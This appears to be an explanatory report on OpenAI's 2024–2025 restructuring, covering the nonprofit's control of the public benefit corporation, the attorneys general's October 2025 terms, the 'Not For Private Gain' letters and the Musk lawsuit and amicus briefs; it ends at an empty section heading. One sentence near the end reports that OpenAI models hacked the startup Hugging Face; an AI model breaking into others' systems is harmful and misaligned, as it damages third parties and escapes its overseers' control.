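# What Former OpenAI Staff and AI Safety Advocates Asked Attorneys General to Do About OpenAI's Restructuring

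## OpenAI's structure and the attorneys general's review

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. The charity, OpenAI, Inc. (the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025), still oversees the business. In December 2024 its board published a plan to change the legal structure linking the two. The plan went through three versions. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had each agreed not to object. Critics often call the restructuring a "conversion", a word OpenAI rejects.

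Former employees and AI safety groups told the attorneys general that a charity created to make advanced AI safe could not give up control of the company building it, at any price. A coalition of California foundations, community groups and unions focused on what the charity's assets were worth and who should hold them.

### The charity and the capped-profit company

The founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware on 8 December 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. Two years later, they filed its certificate of incorporation with California's attorney general, along with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017). Under the certificate, the charity may not serve "the private gain of any person", and the founders "irrevocably dedicated" its property to its charitable purpose. If the charity dissolves, its remaining assets must go to another tax-exempt nonprofit or to government.

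OpenAI's stated purpose was at first to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit. The current wording is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". By artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI means a largely self-directed system that can do most paid work better than people can. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a group of former staff, lawyers and AI safety advocates, centres on the current statement of purpose.

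According to OpenAI (2024), the charity raised $137 million in cash donations, but by 2019 its leaders estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. So they created a for-profit company under the charity, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The limit for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Even with a cap that high, OpenAI said at the time that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff.

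Besides collecting the surplus, the nonprofit had full management control of the for-profit through OpenAI GP LLC, a small management company it wholly owned. The nonprofit's board could make any decision a company's managers can make. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake in the business, and only members without one could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

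OpenAI warned investors at the start of its 2019 paperwork that its duty to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came first. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the operating agreement of a holding company in the group, has a similar warning on its cover. There, the duty to the mission and the Charter takes precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit", and investors are warned that the company might never make one. In the Charter, OpenAI also promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it.

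### Three versions of the plan

By late 2024 OpenAI's investors wanted a more familiar corporate structure. OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion, and Fortune (2026) reported that under the deal's terms the money would turn into debt unless the company restructured.

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would no longer manage any part of the company. It would receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers, hire a staff, and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI's main reason was the need to raise money, and it said investors at this scale "need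 conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. That is true but hard to call a defect, since OpenAI had explicitly told investors in the 2019 documents that the mission came ahead of their returns.

The plan of 5 May 2025 reversed the most contested part of the earlier one. After talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would "control" the PBC and also be a large shareholder in it. Ten days later, in a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) repeated that the nonprofit would remain in control of the whole enterprise. OpenAI also made official its plan to remove the profit cap. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but made less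 sense "in a world of many great AGI companies".

OpenAI had not said what "control" meant. In a follow-up letter that month, Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out that a controlling shareholder of a Delaware corporation does not manage the company. By default, it can only elect directors, sometimes remove them, and vote on fundamental transactions that the directors propose. According to press reports the group cited, OpenAI had not yet settled whether the nonprofit could even fire the PBC's directors. "Control" had meant full management in 2019, but in May 2025 it possibly meant very little.

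In September, board chair Taylor (2025) promised in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that under the PBC's charter "safety decisions must always be guided by this mission". The restructuring closed on 28 October. It turned the business into OpenAI Group PBC, gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the PBC's stock, and removed the profit cap. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit appoints every member of the PBC's board through special voting rights and can replace them at any time. Under this structure, the nonprofit's "control" consists of its power over board appointments, a veto over certain corporate changes, and authority over safety and security. The PBC's own board handles ordinary management.

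### Why two attorneys general had a say

American charities have no owners who can sue on their behalf when directors breach their duties, so the states give that job largely to their attorneys general. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings could review the restructuring because OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom her office identified in this case as "all of humanity" in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California Attorney General Rob Bonta based his claim to authority on the charity's presence in his state. California law makes him the main supervisor of charitable trusts, including charities incorporated elsewhere that do business or hold assets in California, as the recitals of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of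 Understanding* (2025) set out.

Both attorneys general began by investigating. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the planned restructuring, and hired outside counsel and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. On 6 December, one of Bonta's deputies wrote to OpenAI to ask about the restructuring, the value of the charity's assets and any plan to transfer them. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* first described the letter, which relied on the clause about irrevocably dedicated assets.

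Either attorney general could also have sued to try to stop the restructuring, but neither did. They used the threat of a suit to bargain instead. The journalist behind the newsletter Obsolete, who covered the dispute for a year, thought the law was against OpenAI and that the two elected officials' decision not to sue was political. Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for OpenAI's change of course in May, while OpenAI refers to "constructive dialogue". Each finally agreed, on conditions, not to object to the restructuring, which is narrower than approving it.

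The attorneys general had good reason to bargain before the restructuring closed, because they have very little authority over an ordinary public benefit corporation (PBC) afterwards. A PBC's directors must weigh its public benefit goal, but only shareholders with a significant holding can sue them for neglecting it. According to Not For Private Gain, whose May letter was signed by the corporate law professor Michael Dorff, among others, no such suit had been reported in the decade or so since Delaware passed its PBC statute. Attorneys general can hold a charity's directors to their fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act for the charitable purpose, but they have no comparable authority over the directors of a company in which a charity owns shares.

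The attorneys general's authority over OpenAI's business therefore extends about as far as the nonprofit's. When the nonprofit managed everything, they could in principle question any decision the company made. Under the December 2024 plan, they could have questioned little beyond how the nonprofit voted its shares and spent its money.

The May letter explains why giving the nonprofit the power to hire and fire the PBC's directors would not have closed this gap. If the nonprofit fired directors for putting profit ahead of the mission, their replacements would have the same legal duty to balance competing interests, face the same circumstances, and might have to reach the same decision. Changing the outcome would require changing that duty through an unusual provision in the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

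### The October 2025 agreements

The attorneys general obtained such a clause, but it covers only part of what the company does. Their terms are in California's memorandum of understanding, dated 27 October 2025, and Delaware's closely matching statement of no objection, dated the next day.

On safety and security issues, the mission is the only thing the PBC's directors may take into account. They have to leave aside stockholders' financial interests and everything else. OpenAI had to put this rule in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so it binds the directors under corporate law. On everything else, from pricing to lobbying, they balance the mission with stockholders' and other interests. The rule's reach therefore depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. The California Attorney General accepted a memorandum in which the term includes all actions and decisions of the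 nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee but has no general definition. A decision to release a new model is clearly covered, but decisions about how fast to train the next one or what to sell to an army could be argued either way.

The committee stays with the nonprofit. It oversees the safety practices of the whole group and can order safety measures, such as stopping a model from coming out, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow release. The PBC also had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. A board resolution of 15 September 2024 partly defines the committee's authority, but OpenAI has not published it, so outsiders cannot check the full extent of that authority. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC, but he can attend all its board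 meetings as an observer and see the papers. OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance of any material change to the committee's authority.

The nonprofit can appoint and remove the PBC's directors, but only its power to appoint them is exclusive. Obsolete reported at the time that the nonprofit alone could do both, but the California text applies the word "sole" to appointing and not to removing. This is because shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote under the PBC's certificate, whose terms appear in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot, however, remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

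This threat is probably modest for now. If the two-thirds requirement applies to all outstanding shares, then because the nonprofit holds a quarter of them, roughly nine in ten of the rest would have to be voted for removal. The nonprofit would still choose the successor. Issuing new shares would make the vote easier to win.

The overlap between the two boards matters more. When the restructuring closed, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, so nearly all the people with the power to fire PBC directors were PBC directors themselves. The attorneys general asked that a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, and that directors who serve on both boards receive annual training on fiduciary duties.

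OpenAI kept its Charter after the restructuring, but in a weaker legal form. Delaware Department of Justice officials list among OpenAI's commitments that the PBC will use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. Under California's wording, the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use". This keeps the stop-and-assist commitment formally in place, and an attorney general could complain if OpenAI took the Charter down. But Not For Private Gain concluded that the commitment does not legally bind the company, because the Charter is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation.

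Under the remaining terms OpenAI has to keep the two offices informed. In California:

- Members of a committee of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter.
- The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to its mission, a cut in the nonprofit's special rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Bonta may hire experts to review such a step at the nonprofit's expense.
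- The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

The notice gives Bonta time to examine a transaction and, if necessary, sue, but the memorandum does not explicitly give him a veto. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Bonta's promise not to object depends on the information OpenAI gave him being accurate and complete.

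### Class N shares

The nonprofit's corporate powers hang on a special class of stock. Its ordinary shares in the PBC carry its financial stake. Its Class N common stock carries the sole right to appoint directors, together with the right to refuse consent to six kinds of change. Without the nonprofit's written approval the PBC cannot:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- amend the article that states its mission
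- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other stock that votes on directors (with an exception for some Class B shares)
- alter its certificate or bylaws in a way that singles out the Class N holder for harm

The nonprofit could sell its entire financial stake and still choose the PBC's board, because the two kinds of stock are separate. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) warned investors about this in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*. The separation is reassuring for anyone who cares about the mission, since new investors can dilute the nonprofit's financial stake without weakening its right to appoint the board.

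The weakness is that these rights last only "so long as the NFP [the nonprofit] holds Class N Common Stock", and the nonprofit's board can decide to give up the stock. Surrendering it is not on the list of steps that require 21 days' notice, though it would presumably count as a change of control. An attorney general could challenge the surrender as a breach of the directors' duty to the mission, but preventing it falls first to the nonprofit's board, and nearly all of that board's members also sit on the for-profit's board.

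None of this had visibly changed by the autumn of 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed every term that September and found that the nonprofit still held its Class N stock and that OpenAI had not amended the PBC's certificate. Kolter testified in May, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. OpenAI had not yet met two obligations due in late October: publishing its first annual report and naming a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The two directors it added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards.

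OpenAI's finance chief has told staff to expect a stock market listing in 2027 or sooner. The listing would be the first serious test of the Class N rights, and the group wants OpenAI to confirm publicly that those rights and the committee's contract with the PBC will remain in force after the listing. According to Aguilar and Bracy, Bonta's office confirmed in reply to a public records request that it has an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

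## The "Not For Private Gain" letters

On 17 April 2025, a group of former OpenAI employees, lawyers and AI safety advocates sent Bonta and Jennings a letter making a detailed legal case against the December 2024 plan, and published it six days later. Its title, "Not For Private Gain", is a phrase from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, signed first. The other signatories included nine more former employees, among them Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, as well as Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Calvin, Whitmer and Hedley also signed the follow-up letters of May and November 2025.

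The other signatories included the law professors Lawrence Lessig, Lucian Bebchuk and Katharina Pistor, and three Nobel laureates: the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. Hart won the prize for work on contracts, including who should hold control when a contract cannot cover every situation, a question close to the one OpenAI's restructuring raised.

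### Why control has no price

Not for Private Gain (2025) starts with the wording of the nonprofit's charitable purpose, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, and reads it strictly. On this reading, building AGI is one way OpenAI has chosen to pursue the purpose, and it has to give way when the two conflict. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the same point in a 2019 interview: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." In the Charter, OpenAI also promised to consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve that purpose.

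"Not For Private Gain" next argues that the nonprofit's control over the business is the means to this purpose. In a May 2015 email, Altman wrote that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build advanced AI first, and suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. In the letter's reconstruction of the founders' thinking, whoever builds AGI is best placed to make it safe, so the charity had to be at the frontier. But a builder with investors will be tempted to put them first, so the charity also had to be able to overrule the business. Altman was still defending this arrangement before the Senate in May 2023.

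The group identified six safeguards in the old structure. The table shows the status of each one under each version of the plan, and its last column draws on the group's November 2025 assessment.

| Safeguard | From 2019 | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the charitable purpose | Yes | No | No by default | Only for safety and security decisions |
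| Leaders owe the purpose a duty that attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default | Only through the nonprofit's remaining powers |
| Profit cap, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Yes | Reportedly no | No | No |
| Majority-independent board | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No by default | No |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Kept, but outside the PBC's certificate |

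The fifth safeguard was a term in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a key investor, that excluded AGI technology from Microsoft's rights. That exclusion no longer applies. Under the old structure, the nonprofit could have subsidised access to any AGI OpenAI built, handed it to a government, or kept it off the market.

If the charity needs control to do its job, even a fair price would not make up for losing it. The signatories accepted that money can in principle buy influence over how AGI develops, but argued that in practice no sum could now buy as much influence as the nonprofit already had. They asked the attorneys general to imagine a nonprofit founded to keep nuclear technology safe selling its control of the Manhattan Project to a company in 1943 so that it could pursue other good causes. The change of purpose in this analogy matters as much as the sale, because OpenAI's December plan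 would have turned the nonprofit to general charitable work.

The Manhattan Project analogy slightly overstates the argument. The United States had one Manhattan Project, while OpenAI had several serious rivals in 2025, as the signatories pointed out elsewhere in the letter. Control of one laboratory among several is worth less than control of the only one. A very large fund devoted to AI safety might conceivably do more good across the industry than control of OpenAI would, though OpenAI was not proposing such a fund.

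The group's legal argument relied mainly on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case about a charitable foundation. The court held that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's legal powers, even if directors with no personal stake approve it. The group also cited *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, a California case under which a charity must use contributions for the purpose for which it received them, even if the public would benefit from some other use.

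The closest precedent on price came from Pennsylvania, where the attorney general sued in 2002 to stop the Hershey charitable trust from selling its controlling interest in the chocolate company. The court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate, but its ruling does not bind courts in Delaware or California. *Oberly* and *Holt* supply the test, but someone still had to show that giving up control threatened OpenAI's purpose, and neither attorney general asked a court to decide whether it did.

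### OpenAI's need for capital and talent

OpenAI's best counterargument is that control of a laboratory that has fallen behind is worth very little. Besides the need for money, OpenAI cited recruitment in an April 2025 court filing, saying that every significant competitor could offer staff conventional equity. The Charter also supports OpenAI here, because it commits the organisation to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" on the ground that advocacy alone would not be enough.

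The signatories replied that the founders designed the structure knowing it would put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. They argued that an advantage over rivals serves the mission only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead than with whoever would otherwise lead, and they doubted that it was. They cited press reports that OpenAI had cut safety testing short, broken a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team, and pressed departing staff into highly restrictive non-disparagement agreements. They also argued that OpenAI was proposing to give up its legal duty to humanity, which most distinguished it from its competitors. If the worry was that a Chinese company might take the lead, they wrote, OpenAI could lend its computing power and staff to another American company or to the government.

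This evidence both supports and weakens the group's case, since all those lapses happened while the nonprofit had full management control. The group answered in a footnote that the remedy for a broken commitment is to enforce it. That is reasonable advice for an attorney general, but it is less reassuring about the nonprofit's board, which had the power to step in and apparently let much of this happen.

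A better reply was that OpenAI had never explained how nonprofit control made it harder to raise money. Investors' stated complaint was about unfamiliar profit interests, which concerns the profit cap, and the board could already consider investors' interests when that served the mission. Later events partly supported the group's argument. OpenAI restored some nonprofit control within weeks, and investors accepted a restructuring in which the nonprofit appoints the PBC's board. But this control was much weaker than in the 2019 structure, and the signatories never estimated how much OpenAI could have raised with all six safeguards in place.

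The plan also put no price on control. OpenAI promised "one of the best resourced non-profits in history", but the nonprofit would only have swapped the economic interest it already had for shares. When the restructuring closed, *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) made the better argument that the nonprofit now had a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". Under the cap, the largest sums would have come only after the company had succeeded. Getting money earlier is a real advantage, but it does not require giving up control.

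In another footnote, the group accepted that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly. It objected that OpenAI had committed itself to a higher standard, benefited repeatedly from its charitable status, and then tried to drop that standard under the pressure the standard was meant to withstand. This limits the case to OpenAI. It also explains why the group cared so much about enforcement. Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all profess to benefit humanity, so a mission statement by itself does little to distinguish them.

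### What the April letter asked for

The signatories listed 13 questions for the attorneys general to investigate. They asked what had changed between May 2023, when Altman praised the safeguards to senators, and September 2024, when the same safeguards had become obstacles. They also asked which directors would receive equity, whether OpenAI considered any rival "mission aligned", who would own AGI, and who could intervene if the PBC acted in ways clearly harmful to humanity.

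They also asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring and preserve the safeguards. Because those safeguards had not kept management from trying to remove them, the group wanted a stronger nonprofit board as well:

- The attorneys general should see to the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring.
- Most directors should have no direct or indirect personal interest in the for-profit.
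- The board should have enough expertise, staff and money to oversee a company then valued at $300 billion, and prompt answers from management.
- The attorneys general, or an independent body they appointed, should oversee the changes.

The group wanted OpenAI's duty to the mission to be enforceable by the attorneys general, by directors, and by "parties with a special interest in the matter". This went beyond the old structure, which relied on public officials for enforcement. Members of the public ordinarily cannot sue a charity, but courts in many states make an exception for people with a special interest, which roughly means a stake in the charity that the general public doesn't share. A small, identifiable group that a charity exists to serve might qualify.

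A charity for all of humanity has no distinct group of beneficiaries, so a donor, a former employee or a safety organisation would have had to persuade a judge that its stake in OpenAI was different from everyone else's, and might well have failed. If OpenAI's governing documents had listed who qualified, those outsiders could have gone to court even when an attorney general lacked the money or political will. The signatories did not say who should qualify. Their later review of the October 2025 agreements mentions no new right for outsiders to sue, so enforcement still depends mostly on two elected attorneys general.

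### The May letter

After OpenAI announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep "control" after all, Not for Private Gain (2025) wrote to the attorneys general again on 12 May. The group thought the new plan might be a step in the right direction but would by default restore none of the six safeguards.

Under the old structure, the operating agreement put the mission first, and the nonprofit, as manager, could act on that priority itself. A controlling vote in a PBC replaces neither the mission's priority nor the nonprofit's power to act on it directly. The group cited a 2005 Delaware Supreme Court ruling on the limits of voting control.

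If the company were deciding whether to delay a lucrative model for two more months of safety tests, a nonprofit that managed the company could order the delay. A nonprofit that only voted for directors would have to wait for their decision, and could then perhaps replace them. Because a PBC's directors must also weigh profit, they and their replacements might conclude in good faith that their duty was to release the model.

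When someone asked Greg Brockman online in 2019 why OpenAI had not become a public benefit corporation, he replied that it had needed to "custom-write" its rules, including a fiduciary duty to the Charter and full control for the nonprofit.

The group proposed that the PBC's certificate of incorporation require directors and officers to put their duty to the mission and the Charter above everything else, in terms at least as strong as the old operating agreement's. Delaware law allows unusual provisions of this kind. The group also proposed that OpenAI make the duty enforceable in one of two ways. It could give the nonprofit at least the powers it had under the operating agreement, including the power to fire the PBC's executives as well as its directors, and protect those powers from amendment or dilution. Or it could write into the certificate another system of oversight at least as independent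 and robust as that of the attorneys general.

This position was more modest than the one in April, when the signatories had asked for a halt. They now described a PBC they could largely accept. They did not discuss the profit cap or the ownership of AGI, but insisted that they did not mean to minimise either. The narrower request was easier to grant. The mission-only rule that the attorneys general obtained in October is recognisably the first half of this proposed repair, limited to safety and security.

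### The November verdict and its five indicators

In November 2025 Not For Private Gain called the completed restructuring "a substantial improvement" on the original December 2024 proposal but also "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". The group counted 20 concessions and considered the mission-only rule and the nonprofit's approval rights over safety decisions the most important. It regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover other areas where profit and mission conflict, such as lobbying. It called the loss of nonprofit control over AGI "poignant", though it recognised that such control would be hard to reconcile with a stock market listing.

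Besides its shares, the nonprofit received a warrant, which gives it a right to additional shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. In its assessment, the group worried that the warrant rewards the nonprofit for speed when the public might need caution, and that it could bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions about releasing models. The group was more hopeful about the attorneys general. It thought their authority over the business had shrunk, but that regular meetings and specific terms might produce more oversight in practice than a broad power they had seldom used.

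The group then named five things to watch over the following year. The most important was whether directors who sit on both boards could keep their duties to each separate. If they became loyal mainly to the PBC, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire them would do little except protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

The conflict has since intensified. In June 2026 OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). The next month, Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked their appointments to the possible listing. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Taylor welcomed their experience "as OpenAI serves more businesses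 and people around the world". Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors now sit on both boards, compared with seven of eight when the restructuring closed, so more people have divided duties, although the proportion is slightly lower.

OpenAI did much better on appointing a new nonprofit director with relevant expertise. On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee, with only a non-voting observer's seat at the PBC. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests, and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is not a complete outsider, since he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, but in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI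 nor the wider industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the agreements, called this the "bare minimum". The appointment came about six weeks before the attorneys general's deadline and soon after a controversy over OpenAI models that had hacked the startup Hugging Face, and the report card described it as a suspected public relations move. Perhaps it was, but the committee still gained someone with the knowledge the group had asked for.

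The group more clearly failed to get the chief executive it wanted for the nonprofit, someone independent of the PBC with deep expertise in overseeing the PBC's safety decisions. It also thought Altman should be ineligible. OpenAI said in March 2026 that the nonprofit's board was searching for an executive director. The position was still vacant on 23 June, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), and OpenAI does not appear to have filled it since. Inside Philanthropy describes the job as running the philanthropy, which is not the job the group had in mind. Altman remains on the nonprofit's board.

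There is little evidence about the committee's resources, and what exists is not encouraging. The group had asked for full-time staff and outside experts, since part-time directors cannot realistically check the work of thousands of employees. In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation described its team as "still small" and advertised more than 20 jobs. The jobs it highlighted were in grants, recruitment, medical research and AI resilience, with no mention of the committee. At least two committee members, Adam D'Angelo and Paul Nakasone, also sit on the PBC's board. Kolter's testimony that the committee twice requested delays suggests that its approval is not automatic. But Not For Private Gain concluded in September that the nonprofit may lack the staff and access it needs to oversee the PBC properly, while noting that much of the relevant information is not public.

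The last item is disclosure, on which the other four partly depend. The group had asked OpenAI to publish the terms of the warrant, the September 2024 resolution on the committee's authority, and any plan for carrying out the stop-and-assist commitment. It also wanted the PBC's annual report to explain how directors manage their dual roles. The resolution remains unpublished, and the first annual report had not come out as of September 2026. Christiano wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is hard to do without such documents.

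## The court briefs and the "OpenAI Files"

Some of the people behind the "Not For Private Gain" letters had already made their argument to a federal court in Oakland, California, where Elon Musk was suing OpenAI. The judge there had the power to stop the restructuring, but using the lawsuit also tied their argument to a plaintiff who ran a competing AI company.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it more than $44 million and left in February 2018. He started xAI, a competitor, in 2023. In August 2024 he sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had taken his money on the promise that OpenAI would remain a charity. The complaint grew to 26 claims, some about antitrust. The important claim for the restructuring was breach of charitable trust, which rested on the argument that Musk's gifts came with a binding condition on their use.

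Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have frozen the restructuring until trial. A plaintiff seeking one normally has to show that he will probably win, that he would otherwise suffer harm no later judgment could repair, that the balance of hardship favours him, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), issued on 4 March. Musk had emails and social media posts but no contract or gift document, and she called his chance of success "a toss-up". Some of the emails helped him. When he threatened in September 2017 to stop funding what looked to him like a startup, Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" But OpenAI had evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into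 a for-profit.

The rest of the ruling was better for OpenAI's critics. The judge reasoned that if a trust existed, the other three parts of the test would favour Musk too. She agreed that using the public's money to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm", and offered a fast trial on that claim in autumn 2025. But she thought Musk had undermined his claim that a transfer would do irreparable harm by offering in February, on behalf of a group of buyers, to purchase OpenAI's assets for $97.4 billion.

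The judge also considered who could sue. For this motion, she accepted that Musk could bring the trust claim as a settlor, the person whose gift creates a trust. This basis for suing helps large donors but not safety groups. She dismissed a separate claim of self-dealing because California law reserves such claims for the attorney general, a charity's current insiders, and people the attorney general authorises. Musk had asked Bonta to join the case or authorise him. Bonta had not answered when she ruled, and later declined to join.

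The trial began in late April 2026, six months after the restructuring closed. Musk wanted Altman removed from the board and damages for OpenAI's charity, in a lawsuit that The Decoder (2026) valued at $134 billion. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he also asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit status. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had no conditions attached and that the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind.

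On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the time limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on the merits. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, though the judge had suggested that an appeal would be difficult.

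So OpenAI won without any court deciding whether the restructuring breached the nonprofit's duties. But the trial produced evidence that critics could use, and the California coalition cited some of it that same month. Brockman, for example, revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. That is striking for an organisation whose certificate rules out private gain, although the capped-profit structure had always allowed employees to hold a stake.

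### Encode's brief on the public interest

Encode, a youth-led group that had co-sponsored the California AI safety bill SB 1047, filed its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) on 27 December 2024, the day OpenAI published its plan. An amicus brief is a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. One of Encode's lawyers was Tyler Whitmer, who later signed the "Not For Private Gain" letters. Encode supported Musk's request to stop the restructuring but took no side on his antitrust claims. Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not.

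Encode addressed the public interest, the part of the injunction test where an outsider can contribute most. It began with statements from OpenAI's own leaders. Altman had signed one that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and he had said that AGI would "get built exactly once". If that is right, the public has a very strong interest in who controls the company that builds it. Encode added that a judge could accept this argument without believing in the extinction risk, since AI was already causing problems such as disinformation and lost jobs. It also cited polls in which most Americans were worried about AI, though that worry doesn't imply a view on who should run OpenAI.

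Encode then listed what the public would lose if a PBC took over. The largest loss was OpenAI's duty to humanity. OpenAI had described its mission in a federal tax filing as building AI that safely benefits humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate [a] financial return", and in its Charter it had called its duty to humanity its primary fiduciary duty. A PBC's directors have no equivalent duty, since under Delaware's statute the public benefit provisions create no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit.

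Encode also asked how a company required to seek a return for investors could legally honor the stop-and-assist commitment by helping a competitor. A PBC's directors can weigh the public benefit against investors' returns, so they could probably decide in good faith to help a rival. But under the December plan, nobody could have made them do it. The commitment would have become optional, even though it was written for a situation in which keeping it would be extremely expensive.

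The third, less well-known loss is the board's power to wipe out investors' stakes. Altman wrote in an October 2022 text message that the capped-profit structure "also lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". OpenAI published the message two weeks before Encode's filing, in a post attacking Musk's account of its history. A board with this power does not have to worry much about pressure from investors in an emergency. Encode said the power could not survive the restructuring. This was its best example, because good intentions at the PBC could not replace the power. The October 2025 agreements do not appear to give the nonprofit any comparable power over shareholders.

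Four months before the first "Not For Private Gain" letter, Encode also argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. Two prominent computer scientists backed the brief in a press release from Encode (2024). Geoffrey Hinton wrote that letting OpenAI drop its promises when they became inconvenient "sends a very bad message to other actors in the ecosystem". Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that by giving up the ability to protect humanity from OpenAI, the nonprofit's board was "giving up its own reason for existing".

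The judge accepted the brief but did not mention it in her March ruling. She found that an injunction would serve the public if a trust existed, but she relied on OpenAI's certificates of incorporation and on tax-deductible donations, not on AI safety. Encode had therefore helped Musk on the public interest, where he needed it least. He couldn't show that his gifts had created a trust, and no safety group could supply that evidence. The duties Encode described come from the nonprofit's charitable purpose and would exist even if nobody had promised Musk anything, so they were more useful to an attorney general than to him.

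### The former employees' brief

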